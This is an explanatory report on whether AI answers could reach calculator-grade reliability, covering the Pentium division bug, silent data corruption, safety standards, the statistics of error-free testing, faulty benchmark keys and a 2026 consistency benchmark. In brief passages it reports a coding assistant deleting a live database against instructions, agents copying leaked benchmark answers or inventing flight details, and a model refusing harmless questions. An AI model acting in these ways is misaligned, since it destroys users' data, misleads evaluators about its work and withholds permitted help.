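# Which kinds of AI answers could become as reliable as a calculator's, and when

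## What would it mean for AI to be as reliable as a calculator?

Calculator-grade reliability means making so few errors, over a clearly stated range of questions, that a sensible user acts on the answers without checking them. AI systems mostly lack this reliability, and their users know it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a worldwide study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, in which unreliability was the most common worry about AI.

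How close AI can come to a calculator's reliability depends on the kind of question. Arithmetic has exact answers that a cheap device can confirm. A formal proof is written in a language that a computer can check line by line. Questions of fact usually have a right answer too, but somebody has to look it up. In medical triage, which sorts patients by how urgently they need care, two competent nurses may disagree about the right answer.

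A system's error rate is the share of its answers that are wrong, for a stated set of questions and conditions of use. Engineers often count small error rates in nines. A system that is right 99% of the time has two nines, one that is right 99.9% of the time has three, and each further nine cuts errors tenfold. A reasonable working figure for calculator-grade reliability is six nines, or at most one wrong answer in a million. At that limit, someone who asks a hundred questions a day would get a wrong answer about once every 27 years, but a service that answers a billion questions a day would still give a thousand wrong answers daily.

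### Why people trust a calculator, and how calculating hardware fails

A calculator computes a fully specified function, so mathematics determines the right answer for any two numbers and an operation. The user knows which questions the device accepts, and pressing the same keys again gives the same digits. The maker documents the ways it departs from exact arithmetic. For example, it rounds one third to 0.3333333333 and shows an error message when a result is too large for the number format (overflow). Most computers follow a 1985 standard, IEEE 754, under which a basic operation should be accurate to the last binary digit the format holds, as Ken Shirriff explains in *Intel's $475 million error* (2024).

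Shirriff describes a chip that broke this rule. In 1994 the number theorist Thomas Nicely noticed that his computer, which had Intel's new Pentium processor, got some divisions wrong. The Pentium used a fast variant of long division. At each step it took the leading digits of the divisor and of the remainder, and looked up the next digit of the answer in a table with 2,048 cells. The method tolerates a digit that is slightly off, because the next digit can be negative and correct it. But five cells that should have held a 2 held a 0, and the method cannot recover from an error that large. Intel blamed a script that had dropped five entries. Shirriff read the table off the chip's transistors under a microscope and found 16 entries missing, 11 of them harmless, because of a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. Intel first offered new chips only to customers who could show that they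 needed the accuracy, then gave in and replaced the chips for everyone, at a cost of $475 million.

An error rate means very little without a stated range of questions. In 1994, Intel and IBM publicly disagreed about how often the flawed Pentium chip made division errors, and Gwennap's *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, published that December, reported both estimates. Intel assumed random numbers and estimated one wrong result in nine billion divisions, or one every 27,000 years for a spreadsheet user. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also made competing chips, replied that people do not divide random numbers. It estimated one error in 100 million divisions, or one every 24 days, assuming 4.2 million divisions a day. Gwennap thought little of IBM's reasoning, but he also reported the engineer Tim Coe's estimate that divisors just below 3, such as 2.9999995, failed about once in 200,000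 times. If the limit were one error in a million, the chip would pass easily on random numbers but exceed the limit fivefold on divisors just below 3. On certain pairs it failed every time, with no warning on the screen. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and multiplying back gave 4,195,579 instead of 4,195,835.

The Pentium flaw was a design mistake, so nearly every chip sold up to then had it. Data centres have since encountered a different problem, silent data corruption, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without signalling an error. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes a processor that returned 1 instead of 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of −3. A program that relied on such results produced decompressed files of the wrong size, with data missing.

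At Google, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 1,000 chips in a million can corrupt data in this way, with counts from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms. Meta (2025) gives the same rough figure of one device in a thousand, and warns that the faults can reach the output of language models. That figure counts defective chips and, as the blog Computer Architecture Today points out, does not measure how many wrong results they produce. Mitra and colleagues partly addressed this by testing processors already known to be defective, and found a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion chip-hours of checking, or about one every 51 days for a single chip. Defective AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, had a slightly higher rate of 916,000.

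Some of these defects also mean that the same input doesn't always give the same output. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, ran duplicated instructions on more than 3,000 suspect servers at Google and found 100 defective ones. On such hardware, the same instruction with the same inputs in the same program thread can give different results depending on what else the chip is doing. Only one of the servers they analysed reproduced its errors when they tested instructions in isolation. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, also found errors that were hard to reproduce when they studied 23 defective graphics processors from AI training at ByteDance. When they replayed the work that had exposed the fault, some processors failed every time and others about once in 100 million replays.

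Calculators do make errors, but people rely on them because errors are very rare and engineers who catch one can often trace it to a circuit or a cell in a lookup table. *An AI Odyssey, Part 1* argues that the main contrast with AI is that the Pentium's failures could be defined precisely, whereas a probabilistic model's errors are much harder to bound.

### One in a million beside other standards

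People make errors on simple tasks far more often than one time in a million. In Raymond Panko's online collection of human-error studies, the error rate for multiplying five-digit numbers is about 1.5%, which falls short of two nines (99% accuracy).

Safety engineers work with much smaller numbers. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, of which level 4 is the strictest. IEC (1997) defines each level on two scales. One measures failures per demand, for equipment that sits idle until something goes wrong, such as an emergency shutdown system. The other measures dangerous failures per hour, for equipment in frequent or constant use.

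| Case | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Person multiplying five-digit numbers | about 15,000 wrong answers in a million | Panko's collection |
| Safety integrity level 4, on demand | 10 to 100 failures in a million demands | IEC |
| Calculator-grade reliability | at most 1 wrong answer in a million | working figure |
| Flawed Pentium, random divisions | about 1 wrong result in 9 billion | Intel, via Gwennap |
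| Safety integrity level 4, continuous use | 1 to 10 dangerous failures in a billion hours | IEC |
| US aviation target | 1 catastrophic error in a billion flight hours | Rabanser and colleagues |

Secondary accounts of level 4 vary. Rabanser and colleagues, for instance, list it as a failure probability below one in 100,000, but in the standard that figure is the band's lower limit, not its upper limit. The standard forbids designers to claim a lower probability for a single safety system. The reason it gives is that one failure in 100,000 demands, or one in a billion hours, was the limit of what relatively complex programmable systems could achieve at the time. One wrong answer in a million is therefore ten times stricter, per use, than the best claim the 1997 text allows.

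Under the version for the process industry, IEC (2003), designers should avoid depending on a single level 4 function where they reasonably can, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain. General-purpose industrial controllers can qualify for level 2 based on their record in prior use, but only if an assessment shows, among other things, that the system "does not use artificial intelligence".

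Converting between errors per hour and errors per answer requires knowing how many questions a system answers in an hour. A system that answers 1,000 questions an hour and gets one in a million wrong makes an error about once every 1,000 hours. That is a million times more often than the aviation target allows, but the aviation target covers only catastrophes, and most wrong answers are not catastrophic.

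### Consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded harm

A single error rate hides how a system fails. Rabanser and colleagues, a group at Princeton, looked at how aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control treat reliability, and drew out four dimensions that they then measured in AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions. (In their tests, reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy.)

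Consistency means that a system behaves the same way every time it runs under identical conditions, as a calculator with working hardware always does. One measure of consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated attempts that succeed. The score is 0 when the system succeeds half the time and 1 when it always succeeds. It is also 1 when the system always fails, so a consistent system can still give wrong answers.

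A system is robust if it still performs well when conditions change, such as when a tool times out, a date arrives in another format, or a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Calculators largely avoid this problem because their keys allow few ways to pose a question. But the user has to translate a real problem into keystrokes, and if they press the wrong key, the calculator gives the correct answer to a different problem.

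A predictable system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Part of this is calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Calibration alone may not help the user much. A model that states 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

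A system with useful confidence scores can abstain, or decline to answer instead of guessing. Abstention lowers the error rate, which counts only the answers given, but a system that declined every question would be useless despite making no errors. Any claim of a low error rate therefore needs to include the share of questions answered. A calculator has no confidence scores, but its error message after a division by zero is a form of abstention, and its documented limits cover most other cases it can't handle reliably. The flawed Pentium failed badly in this respect because its wrong quotients looked just like its correct ones.

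The fourth dimension is bounded harm, which Rabanser and colleagues call safety. It means that the consequences of failures stay within acceptable limits. A calculator doesn't meet this standard by itself. It takes no actions, which helps, but it does nothing to limit the harm from a wrong digit in a drug dose. People accept that risk because wrong digits are so rare. Agents have more ways to do harm directly. In one incident that Rabanser and colleagues list, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

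All four dimensions are separate from accuracy. A calculator that always displayed 7 would be perfectly consistent and quite robust, even though it was usually wrong. To be as reliable as a working calculator, an AI also needs a low error rate.

### How a language model produces an answer

Most of the AI systems considered here are built on language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text. A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Unlike a calculator, this process doesn't apply a specified function to the question, so getting the right answer depends on training having made its tokens probable enough.

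The same question can get different answers, most obviously because the software draws tokens at random. Developers can prevent this by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the most probable token. Rabanser and colleagues note that outputs can vary even then. Computers round after every step, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In standard double precision, 10^16 + 1 − 10^16 comes to 0 from left to right, and to 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. Busy servers process requests in batches of varying size, which can change the order of the sums inside the model. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

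Engineers can remove this kind of variation, and repeatability is the easiest part of the calculator standard for AI to meet. Zheng and colleagues made the training of large models repeatable to the last bit with no measurable loss of speed. But a fully repeatable model may give the same wrong answer every time, and it may give a different answer when the user rewords the question.

Two further features affect accuracy. Many current models reason in writing before they answer, generating intermediate steps that become part of the text they use to produce the final answer. Many can also call tools. The model generates a request in a set format, such as for a calculation or a web search. An ordinary program around the model, often called a scaffold, carries out the request and inserts the result into the text. A model that makes mistakes on long multiplications can therefore use a calculator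 for them.

A model's reliability can differ from that of the system built around it. Suppose a calculator tool errs once in a billion uses, but the model passes it a wrong number from the user's question once in 10,000. The system then errs about once in 10,000 uses, and a better calculator would not improve it. A scaffold can also make a system more reliable than its model if it includes a checker, which is a procedure, program or person that accepts or rejects the model's answers. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark and caution that another could have given a quite different reliability profile. An AI product's error rate therefore applies only to a particular model version with particular tools, instructions and settings, and must be measured again if any of them changes.

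## How could anyone show that an AI errs less than once in a million answers?

The direct method is to ask the AI many questions and count its mistakes. To support a claim of at most one error in a million, testers need about three million answers with no mistakes. Collecting that many answers is fairly easy, but judging them all correctly and making sure the questions resemble the ones people really ask are much harder.

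### The rule of three

Suppose a system gets each answer wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets n answers in a row right is then (1 − p)^n. If a tester sees n right answers and no wrong ones, the largest plausible p is, by convention, the one that gives such a run a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and the largest plausible p is about 3/n.

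This result is called the rule of three. After n independent tests with no error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies apply it to side effects that never appeared in their trials. A perfect score on 544 questions shows only that the error rate is below about 0.55%. A system that gets one answer in 200 wrong would have about one chance in 15 of a perfect score on such a test. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports that an AI system that turns plain-language descriptions into engineering models succeeded in all 604 trials. That supports a failure rate below about 0.5%.

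| Claimed error rate | Error-free tests needed | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

These are minimum figures. If one error turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4.7 million answers instead of three million. A system with an error rate of exactly one in a million would pass the three-million-answer test only 5% of the time, and one with an error rate of one in ten million would pass 74% of the time.

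Measuring an error rate takes more tests than showing that it is below a given limit. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating an error rate of one in 100,000, with a standard error a tenth that size, takes about ten million model runs. Estimating a rate of one in a million with the same relative precision would take 100 million.

### The 1993 case against relying on tests

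Two papers published in 1993 argued that testing could not establish the reliability expected of aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. There was still a reason to demand such reliability. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

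Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Extrapolating the trend, they found that the program would need 23 fixes to meet the aircraft target and that finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In a study of large IBM programs, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the gain from removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

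Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a program is to keep running without failure, given only its record so far. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the chance that it doubles its failure-free run is only 50%. If we count answers instead of hours, a system that has given three million answers without an error has a 75% chance of getting the next million right and about a 0.3% chance of getting the next billion right.

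Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Many AI uses fit this exception better than flight control does. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and one error in a million answers is a far less strict target than one failure in ten billion hours.

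But Butler and Finelli added that testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which can take much longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) came to a similar view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the testing equipment and the procedure that judges the answers. They also wrote that the limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available, although their earlier paper was commonly read as setting a fixed numerical limit.

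### Proof, prior evidence and monitoring

Engineers can supplement tests with a mathematical proof that the design is correct. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the people and programs that produce proofs make mistakes, and that a proof covers a formal description of a product, which may not match the real product. Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system with it in mind. That is a problem for language models, because training sets their parameters and no engineer designs them one by one.

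Engineers can still prove things about a simpler program that works alongside a model. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes one such method, which pairs a complex main system with a backup so simple that it may be perfect. If the main system fails once in 1,000 uses, and assessors put the chance that the backup has any flaw at one in 1,000, they can multiply the two figures to support a claim of one failure in a million uses.

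Earlier evidence can also reduce the amount of testing needed. The rule of three uses only the test results, and its 95% means that if the true error rate were above the bound, a run that long without errors would happen at most 5% of the time. Bayesian methods start from a probability based on what assessors already know and update it as results come in. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies a cautious version to self-driving cars. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. With the cautious Bayesian method, assessors who are already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human need only 69 million, but those who are only 10% sure need 476 million, because the method makes the least favourable assumptions about whatever they don't know.

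The same formula works for answers. If assessors are 90% sure that an AI errs at most once in 100 million answers, about 750,000 error-free tests are enough to support a claim of one in a million. They can rely on so few tests only if they have good grounds for being 90% sure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for cars, this confidence could come from a conventional safety system that backs up the machine-learning software and is simple enough to verify separately. A language model used on its own has no such backup.

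A third source of evidence is actual use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company deploys vehicles in stages to limit the early risk, and each stretch of safe operation strengthens the case for the next stage. An AI service that answers a billion questions a day would produce three million answers in under five minutes, but they count as evidence only if somebody would have noticed the errors. Zhao warns that user feedback is selective, and a user who accepts a wrong date in a history answer has no reason to report it.

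### What breaks the calculation for AI

**Test questions can differ from real use.** Reliability engineers use the term "operational profile" for the kinds of demands users place on a system and how often each occurs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's reliability as its chance of completing a given number of future tasks without failure under a stated profile. In the paper's evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. At those rates, a user who asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see errors about 13% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 41%.

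At one error in a million, even a tiny mismatch between the test questions and the questions people actually ask matters. Suppose one question in 10,000 is of a type that the model gets wrong a tenth of the time. That type alone causes ten errors per million answers, and a test set that leaves it out will show none of them. Kim and colleagues found that real failures cluster in this way. They took several school arithmetic problems and generated about 100,000 variants of each. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of one small model, gpt-oss-20b, came from variants that contained the fraction 2/7.

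Kim and colleagues used this clustering to test models with fewer runs. Their method starts with random variants, learns which values tend to cause failures, and tests those more often. It then gives the failures less weight to correct for this oversampling. In the best case, this cut the number of model runs 156-fold. The method also distinguished a model with an error rate of 0.025% from one with a rate of 0.061%. But it can't start learning until a failure occurs, so it would work poorly at one error in a million. It also needs a list of the possible questions, which a template provides but a chat window doesn't, because users can type anything. *Lumos* (2025), a method for certifying systems built on language models, requires testers to specify a distribution of prompts first, and its guarantee covers only that distribution.

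**Dependent errors.** Suppose testers write 1,000 rewordings of each of 3,000 questions. If the model's success depends only on the underlying question, the three million tests contain only as much information as 3,000, and a perfect score supports a claim of at most about one error in 1,000. Repeating a question word for word has the same weakness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example from software tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours. An agent based on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Long conversations also create dependence, because an early mistake stays in the text that the model uses for later answers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore limit their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session.

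Even well-known benchmarks contain wrong answer keys, which cause correct answers to be counted as errors. Testers often use a second language model as the judge, and it can make mistakes too. Suppose a system errs once in a million answers and the judge wrongly rejects one correct answer in 1,000. In three million tests, the judge will raise about 3,000 false alarms, while the system will make about three real errors. People can recheck the flagged answers, but that won't catch real errors the judge accepted. If the judge accepts half of the real errors, testers need six million tests with no confirmed errors, instead of three million, to show that the error rate is below one in a million.

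*Noisy but Valid* (2026) accounts for imperfect judges by using a small set of answers with trusted labels to adjust the pass mark. That can work for ordinary error rates. But at one in a million, testers would need to know the judge's own false-alarm rate to better than one in a million, which would take millions of trusted labels.

An update to an AI system can invalidate earlier test results, even when the model and its instructions stay the same. Zhao also counts the documents the model can retrieve, its filters and the software that routes requests as part of the tested version. Zhao cites a study that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only months apart.

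Some of the evidence from before an update may still count, depending on how sure assessors are that the update did no harm. Zhao and colleagues considered a self-driving car that gets a software update after 69 million miles without a death. If assessors are certain that the new version is no worse, they need no further testing. If they are 99% sure, they need another 19 million miles, and if they are 80% sure, 170 million. The last figure is more than the original version needed, because that version had a strong safety case for its own design, while the update is only probably no worse. For AI, repeating three million tests after every update is practical if a computer can judge the answers, but if people have to judge them, they must do the same work again each time.

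### Why METR does not publish a 99% time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, faces the same problems when measuring much lower levels of reliability. It uses more than a hundred software tasks to estimate an AI agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes at a given success rate. Task length is the time a human expert takes. METR publishes time horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%.

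METR gives several reasons for not reporting it at 99%. An accurate figure would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes human completion times harder to measure reliably. The result would also be much more sensitive to broken tasks and to choices of method.

In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that measuring 99% time horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, which matches the rule of three for a 1% failure rate. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible, even a perfect agent would score only 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% time horizon as zero. Estimates at lower success rates already depend on the statistical model. In March, METR (2026) found that most reasonable changes to its model lower the recent 50% estimates, and that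 many of them raise the 80% estimates. METR expects time horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, but has not measured this.

### Testing every case, or proving them all

Testers can try every question if the range is small enough. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, and a computer can check each product instantly. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, one full pass without errors proves that it will answer every question in that range correctly. If it draws its answers at random, one pass tests only one of the answers it might give for each pair. Larger ranges soon become impossible to cover. Trying every pair of ten-digit numbers would take about 2,600 years at a billion tests a second.

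Knowing how a system works inside can make an exhaustive check much smaller. Engineers could have run billions of random divisions on the flawed Pentium chip without seeing an error, but they would have found the missing entries in its lookup table by comparing each of the 2,048 cells with a correct formula. They can't check a language model this way because it has no such table of answers.

A mathematical proof can cover an unlimited range of cases, such as whole numbers of any length, but only if somebody can define the right answer exactly. Arithmetic allows all three approaches: testing every case for short numbers, proving that a calculating program is correct, and sampling the answers of a language model that works without a calculator. In formal mathematics, a proof checker (a program that verifies every step) checks each answer separately, so users don't need to know how often the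 model fails, as long as they trust the checker and make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

Questions of fact have no formal definition of a right answer, and some of the answers change over time, so testers have to take a sample of the AI's answers and look each one up. At two minutes each, three million answers would take one person about 50 working years to check. Medical triage is even harder to test, because clinicians would have to judge every case. If they disagreed on just 1% of three million cases, they would dispute 30,000, while an AI that met the one-in-a-million standard would make only about three errors.

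## Does a near-perfect benchmark score mean a model can be trusted?

A near-perfect score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key, is weak evidence that people can act on a model's answers without checking them. A model that scores 98% gets one question in 50 wrong, an error rate 20,000 times the working limit of one in a million. The score also doesn't show whether the model would answer the same question correctly again, and some of the missing 2% may come from mistakes in the answer key.

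### How faulty answer keys hide the last percent

A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores level off near the top, often at 90% to 95%, and researchers blame the remaining errors on faulty questions. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, point out that developers then move on to harder tests, so they have little reason to fix the last errors.

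To find out whether the questions were to blame, Vendrow and colleagues took samples from fifteen older benchmarks and put each question to several models. They inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One school arithmetic problem, for example, gave the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end. They removed 662 of 3,662 questions, 352 of them from a single set about images. They call the cleaned sets platinum benchmarks, because a perfect model should be able to score 100% on them.

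About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, turned out to be faulty. The best models at the time scored about 95% on it, so the score alone couldn't show whether they made many mistakes or none. If 5% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores 95% and one that makes a mistake once in 1,000 questions scores about 94.9%, a difference too small to detect with a few hundred questions. A model that scored 99% would have to match at least four-fifths of the wrong answers, which would suggest that the key was in its training data.

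The models still made real mistakes after the cleaning. On most of the platinum benchmarks, no model scored 100%. In one question, someone who can't find a spoon stirs their coffee with a pen, which is a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, answered that the pen, not the coffee, got full of ink. The cleaning was probably incomplete too, because a faulty question goes unnoticed whenever every model gives the answer in the key.

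Keys for agent benchmarks are harder to get right because they have to specify actions as well as answers. In τ-bench, from the company Sierra, an agent works in customer service. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes database records, and must follow a written policy. In an audit at Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (*SABER*, 2025) found faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one, the policy allowed compensation for a delayed flight only after the customer changed or cancelled the booking. The customer wanted to do neither, but the key still required a $150 certificate, so an agent that followed the policy failed.

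Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, audited the same 50 tasks before they learned of Amazon's results, and found 25 faulty. Twenty tasks were judged faulty in both audits and nine in only one. Two language models given the same job flagged 35 and 33 tasks. When Kirgis and colleagues left out their 25 faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that agents completed on all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that agents passed fewer than 2% of the faulty tasks on all five. But the audit began with tasks that agents almost never completed, so it was more likely to find answer keys that rejected correct work than ones that accepted incorrect work.

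Answer keys sometimes pass bad work. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines runs on τ-bench's airline tasks that were scored as successes although the agent had broken the rules of the job. A language model picked out 131 such cases from three agents, and a check by hand confirmed about 95% of them. Some involved miscalculated refunds or invented flight details. Agents can also score well by finding the answers instead of working them out. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that copied from a benchmark's published dataset online, and others that found the fix for a software bug in a later version of the same code. Lax keys and leaked answers make a model look better than it is, so they are more dangerous to someone deciding whether to stop checking its work than keys that underrate the model by failing correct answers.

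### One success in several attempts, or success every time

When a model attempts a task k times, pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. A mathematician looking for a proof may care about pass@k, since one correct proof is enough if a computer can recognise it. An airline that wants every refund handled correctly cares about pass^k.

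Suppose a model gets 90% of attempts right and its errors fall at random. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%, while the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Over 20 attempts, the chance that all succeed falls to about 12%. If the model instead always gets the same nine tasks in ten right and always fails the tenth, its single-attempt score, pass@k and pass^k are all 90%, however many attempts it makes.

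| How the errors fall | One attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random across attempts | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| Always on the same tenth of tasks | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A system that erred once in a million attempts, at random, would get 1,000 attempts in a row right 99.9% of the time.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 researchers at Google published a benchmark built around these measures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 questions, which people find easy. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the task the same. More than half of the questions, 316, include an image.

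Kelly and colleagues gave the exam to 18 models, without search or other tools, and had each model attempt every question six times. A question's pass^4 score is the share of possible groups of four attempts that contain no mistake. If a model gets five of the six attempts right, five of the 15 groups contain no mistake, so the question scores one-third. Multiplying the scores of the four questions in a family gives family pass^4, the estimated chance that a model gets all 16 attempts right, four at each question.

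| Model | One attempt | All four attempts at a question | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
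| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but they averaged 85.8% when all 16 attempts in a family had to succeed. Small differences between models on single attempts became large ones on families. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on families.

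The family scores would be even lower if errors fell at random. At 97.8% per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra would get 16 independent attempts right only about 70% of the time, not 92.4%. But its errors cluster on a few questions. It scored 97.9% when one success in four attempts was enough and 97.5% when all four had to succeed, so it must have got most of its failed questions wrong nearly every time. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family scores came from questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and about half from questions that it sometimes got right. A user can discover an intermittent failure by asking again, but can't distinguish a constant failure from a dependable answer that way.

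Different models often failed the same question. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong. The models made only 11 mistakes on the other three variants combined, although reviewers had checked that all four posed the same task.

Models had the most trouble with pictures. The top nine scored 83% to 98% on mathematics and symbol manipulation, 74% to 89% on reasoning and language, 72% to 90% on spatial and positional questions, and 62% to 90% on vision. Claude Fable 5.2 read a sample of the wrong answers and attributed 73% of all wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% of the total, and miscounted objects 23%. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the perception share at 72%. Both figures partly reflect the large number of questions with images.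 They also describe weak models better than strong ones, because the top five models gave only about 9% of the wrong answers.

Some errors had nothing to do with seeing. In 8% of wrong answers, the model overlooked a changed detail in a well-known puzzle and solved the original version, or accepted a false premise. Smaller models sometimes worked out the right result step by step but then gave a different final answer.

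More reasoning before the answer helped much more with symbols than with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its family score on mathematics and symbols rose from 55.1% to 97.5%, but its score on vision rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. The benefit also varied between models. Across the whole exam, Claude Sonnet 5.5's family score nearly doubled, from 35.3% to 67.6%, while Gemini 4 Neon's did not improve.

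For comparison, four people answered each candidate original, using at most pen and paper. They got 80.3% of answers right across 315 candidates, and 90.8% on the 136 that reached the final exam. The second figure is inflated because Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least three of the four people solved it. The best models still did better on a single attempt. The people did not try the variants or repeat any questions, so there is no human score for 16 successes out of 16. People were most accurate on vision and least accurate on mathematics and symbols, while the models showed the opposite pattern.

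### Why the exam does not give everyday error rates

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models get wrong. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. Reviewers also required that a failure look absurd for a system that can do advanced mathematics. Nearly all the models in the main results came out after this selection, so the questions weren't chosen for those models' own mistakes, but new models may share weak spots with the older ones.

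GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers in 2.2% of its attempts on the exam. If one everyday question in 1,000 resembled those on the exam, and the model never erred on the rest, it would make 22 errors in a million everyday questions. If one in ten did, it would make 2,200. The exam can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because its questions are not a sample of what people ask. But the result does suggest that this model would miss the one-in-a-million standard unless fewer than about one everyday question in 22,000 resembled those on the exam.

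The exam counts refusals as failures, just like wrong answers, and one refusal among the sampled attempts lowers the score of a whole family. Refusals took 4.4 points off Claude Opus 5.5's score, although the questions were harmless.

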